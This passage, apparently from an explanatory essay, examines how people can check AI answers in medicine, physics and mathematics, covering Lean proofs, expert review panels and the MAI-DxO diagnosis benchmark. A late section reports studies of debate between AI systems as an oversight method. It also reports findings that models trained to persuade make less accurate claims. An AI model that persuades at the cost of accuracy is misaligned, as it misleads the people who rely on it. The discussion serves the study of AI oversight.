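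Questioning the chatbot further achieved much less. The researchers gave the same people a list of follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. People kept the answer they already had in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases, partly because they had seen the chatbot repeat itself, and fell in 8. Asking for sources was more useful. ChatGPT supplied them in 17 of 48 cases before people saw the list and in 30 of 47 afterwards.

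Comparing an answer's conclusion with its own figures and reasons also helps. A man who reads in a chatbot's reply that his numbness is harmless can check whether the same reply lists sudden numbness as an emergency sign. If it does, he should act on that warning. A reply's consistency is only weak evidence that it is correct, because most of Theta's wrong explanations were also consistent.

When a system marks doubtful passages, readers can reasonably start by checking those, but a dose or a deadline for seeking care is worth checking even when unmarked.

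These habits also make people less likely to reject good advice. In the experiment with Theta, participants who opened a link accepted 82% of right answers, while those who had links but didn't open them accepted 75%. If opening links caused this difference and the one for wrong answers, a reader who opened them for 1,000 answers from a system that was right 95% of the time would accept about 66 more right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones. Participants who opened a link spent about a minute longer on the question, on average.

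## Relying on AI where even experts struggle to check it

A patient who doubts an AI system can ask a doctor, which helps as long as the doctor is right more often than the system. On some hard problems, doctors no longer are. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and announced the results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In MAI-DxO, several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and debate them before the system answers. The study tested the system on simulated versions of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which it asked questions and ordered tests before naming a diagnosis.

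Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right on 83% of these cases. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from American emergency departments, the tool scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians' working conditions explain some of the gap. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that an earlier version of Microsoft's system got up to 85% of cases right, compared with 19.9% for 21 doctors. But those doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out. In the 2026 figures, access to reference materials closed a little under a quarter of the gap. The physicians were also generalists, and a hospital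 would normally pass cases this hard to specialists or a team. The study therefore shows that the system beats the doctor a patient is likely to see first, but not that it beats the best medical care available.

Simulated cases also leave out much of medicine. Each has a known diagnosis, and the journal chose it because it was instructive, so the test is weak evidence of how the system would handle patients with nothing seriously wrong. The facts are already in the case file, whereas participants in the study by Bean and colleagues often failed to give a chatbot the details it needed. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test the system in real care. Until that study is finished, the 83%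 measures only how well the system solves written cases. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the system's performance depends heavily on the underlying AI model, so the product's name alone doesn't guarantee an 83% score.

### When distrust costs more than trust

The more accurate a system is, the more right answers its users lose by doubting it. Let a be the share of its answers that are right. Let d be the share of wrong answers that people reject, f the share of right answers they reject, and h the chance that someone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. If every question has one right answer, rejecting answers changes the share of people who end up with it by

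(1 − a) × d × h − a × f

In Denecke and Gabarron's study of common symptoms, participants rejected 57.9% of wrong answers and 13.6% of right ones. At those rates, readers would reject the following numbers out of 100 answers.

| Share of answers that are right | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 | 7 |
| 83% | 10 | 11 |
| 95% | 3 | 13 |

If a system is right half the time, these readers gain from doubting it as long as they can find the right answer often enough elsewhere. If it is right 83% of the time, their doubts leave them worse off even if they find the right answer every time they reject a wrong one. In that best case, doubting helps only when the system is right less than 81% of the time. If they find the right answer only 36% of the time, like the physicians with reference materials, that threshold falls to about 60%.

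The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some wrong answers are so dangerous that avoiding them is worth losing many right ones. It also assumes that people spot errors as well as they did with heartburn and fever. They are probably worse at it with rare diseases, so rejecting answers would do even more harm there.

A patient who follows the AI only when a doctor agrees with it, and otherwise follows the doctor, is following the doctor every time. On Microsoft's hardest cases, that would mean 64 wrong diagnoses in 100 instead of 17. When the two disagree, the patient would do better to ask for a specialist.

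### When the answer key is wrong

Experts checking AI answers in theoretical physics have found that the mistakes can be their own. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 problems that other physicists had solved but never published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each would take a leading physicist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got nearly 90% right when marked against the physicists' solutions. When the researchers showed it those solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its response attributed the errors to the physicists' solutions. It was right in every disputed case but one, which raised its score to 49 out of 50.

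Anyone who had sided with the experts in those disputes would nearly always have been wrong. The experts were still useful as checkers, because they could recognise a subtle error once the model had pointed it out. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now runs one of his old papers through the model every day. A lay person can't follow such an argument but can see whether the experts have conceded. A concession is strong evidence that the model was right, because it goes against the experts' interest.

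Raju does not plan a second version of the test. He told Kagan-Kans that it had reached "the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". For problems beyond that, physicists have no known answers to compare with an AI's, so they need another way to tell whether it is right.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof that is written out in full in the programming language Lean. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

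Expert opinion alone had been less dependable. Early in 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. After feedback from experts, the company thought at least five were likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In June, a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. One risk it lists is that an AI proof can look convincing but contain an almost invisible error, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Lay readers have the same problem with medical answers, and a mechanical check is a remedy for it.

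But the check applies to the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the headline. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers" and get a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more likely to mislead, because its proof will pass.

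In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who assumed so would have been wrong about roughly one theorem in eight. Those main results may still be true, but the evidence for them is an ordinary written proof.

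Even specialists can be unable to check whether a theorem's version in the proof language Lean matches the original, whereas a lay reader can compare a sentence with the web page it cites. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result about the building blocks of symmetry. To understand the statement it proved, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult definitions, and thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that the system had managed to prove it.

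Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. The writer's computer ran out of memory checking it, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. So most people who are told a proof was "checked in Lean" are still taking someone's word for it. That word is unusually reliable if the code is public, because anyone with a big enough computer could expose a false claim.

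### The Yang–Mills review

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory shows what lay people can rely on when a result is far too hard for them to understand. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the pure theory exists in four dimensions. This is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, the mass gap, remained open. According to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026), the written proof is 1,147 pages long. Even most physicists will not read it because of its length.

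OpenAI took the proof to five outside experts, who reviewed it under their own names. David Gross, the chair, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the strong force. Arthur Jaffe co-wrote *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the Millennium Prize problem, with Edward Witten. Michael Douglas had already translated a simpler quantum field theory into Lean (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization of QFT*). Goldman counted appraisals by people who vet experts as evidence a novice can use, and here the novice can also easily look up the reviewers' qualifications.

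*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's fourth statement, is about a page long and mostly in plain English. It explains that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The reviewers also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

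This gives a lay reader considerable reassurance. The computer rules out a faulty step, and the reviewers have addressed the gap between the formal theorem and the headline, which no computer could do. Their criticisms make their acceptance more credible, because a panel willing to say publicly that the first version was too weak and the credits inadequate would probably also have said so if the proof had failed.

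The reader still has to notice how much the review covers. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the institute in Santa Barbara where Gross works, says the AI result also concerns the fuller theory of the strong force and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. On 25 November, after complaints that it was holding back the proofs, the committee released everything else it had from OpenAI and marked each item as unassessed. Someone who saw only that the committee had published a proof could easily mistake publication for approval. Announcements can also overstate results. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published proof made a narrower claim than OpenAI had made at the launch.

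### An enzyme that no proof checker can settle

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI agents had discovered an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. About 950 agents had searched genetic databases for 21 hours and found what the company described as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that in early October nobody yet knew what the system did.

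The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery attributed to Claude "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

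No program can settle this the way Lean settles a proof. Other biologists can search the same databases to see whether the pattern is there, but finding out what the enzymes do takes experiments with cells, and establishing who found them first requires private records. Both parties have an interest in the outcome, and a lay reader has no way to check either account.

The dispute over novelty doesn't make the finding less likely to be true, though. Two teams finding the same pattern independently would be a reason to believe it exists. If Claude's search drew on the Copenhagen work, the agreement adds little, as when Goldman's second adviser repeats the first. The Copenhagen team's evidence would still support the pattern. Mestre's objection mainly weakens the claim that AI made the discovery by itself. Someone deciding how far to trust Claude's biology should therefore give the episode less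 weight than the announcement suggested, and wait for laboratory results before believing anything about what the enzymes are for.

Some parts of physics are harder still to check. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) divides the field by whether there is a way to settle if an answer is right. In quantum gravity, the observations that could decide between theories would need machines far beyond current technology, and an AI can produce consistent theories that nobody can test. A lay person who asks which of these theories is true should not expect a reliable answer from any AI, however well it calculates.

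### AI systems that argue opposite sides

When no program or experiment can check an answer, researchers have had two AI systems argue against each other before a less knowledgeable judge. They hope a false claim will be harder than a true one to defend against a capable opponent.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this with models that are now old. Two models defended different answers to a question about a story. The judges could not read the story, but they saw the debaters' quotations from it, which a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

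In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate not on stories but on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already have firm opinions. Judges who saw a debate were 4% to 10% more accurate than those who heard from a single AI adviser. On COVID-19, debate raised accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptics.

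The judge also needs something to check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen. On other tasks, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. A medical dispute may resemble either kind of task. If one system can quote a guideline that lists sudden numbness as a sign of stroke, the man with the numb fingers can check the quotation, but if both appeal to clinical judgement, he can only compare their styles.

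People who consult a single adviser lack even the modest protection of hearing an opponent. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feeling convinced gave participants without feedback no reason to think the answer was more likely to be right. The assistants were instructed to take a side, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't, so the result shows that feeling convinced is weak evidence that an answer is right when the adviser has been told to argue for it.

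### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Levy's worry about skilled debaters therefore also applies to AI, whatever the subject and whichever side it argues.

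Persuasiveness can be a misleading cue to accuracy. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk to 19 language models about political issues, and checked the models' factual claims. Special training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate.

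A persuasive medical answer is not in itself a bad sign, since an accurate answer with clear reasons ought to be convincing. The study compared ways of building and instructing models, and its questions were political. The harm seems to come from rewarding persuasion when no opponent argues back. In Khan's debates, more persuasive models faced equally persuasive opponents, and accuracy rose. Lay users can rarely tell which goal a developer has rewarded.

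### Is deference safe?

People who favour relying on accurate AI systems can point out that nearly all knowledge depends on trusting things we can't check ourselves. A patient doesn't check the laboratory's blood test, and the doctor who reads it couldn't build the machine. They can reasonably trust the result because someone has measured how often the machine is right. Marchal and colleagues defend a functional view, on which an AI whose outputs are reliably accurate deserves the same trust. The physicists' faulty answer key and the calculation about rejection both support this view. A person without a doctor may also have to guess if they don't defer to the AI.

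Critics can accept all of this and still object that a blood test has known error rates on the patients who take it, while an AI's accuracy is known only for questions that somebody could mark. MAI-DxO has been scored on published cases, but not on how well it handles a stranger's description of a symptom such as numb fingers. There will be fewer such scores as systems overtake the people who write the tests, as Raju has found. A mistake in a widely used system also reaches all its users at once, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. Doctors can also lose their licences, but there may be nobody to hold accountable when a chatbot misleads a patient.

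Deferring to AI could also erode the expertise needed to check it. According to Huxiu, submissions to the main online archive for theoretical high-energy physics have risen by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. Physicists therefore have more to check, while AI now does the calculations that young physicists used to develop their judgement. Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for the time being. If many others do the same, fewer people may be qualified to review the next Yang–Mills proof.

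Much of the disagreement is about who should do the checking. Almost nobody expects patients to verify a diagnosis or newspaper readers to verify a proof. Defenders of deference rely on someone having measured the system's accuracy. Critics want whoever does this to be independent, to keep measuring, and to have the power to act on the results. That is reasonable, and the Yang–Mills committee made a similar demand of itself. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the group applying a policy on delaying results should not also set it, and proposed an open discussion among physicists, preferably under a professional society.

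Lay users cannot wait for such institutions to exist for every question. They can reasonably follow a system that outsiders have tested on similar questions and found more accurate than the available alternatives, even when its answer is surprising. A system's fluency and its successes in other fields are poor substitutes for outside testing, since the Navier–Stokes proof, for example, is no evidence that a model can tell a pressed nerve from a stroke.
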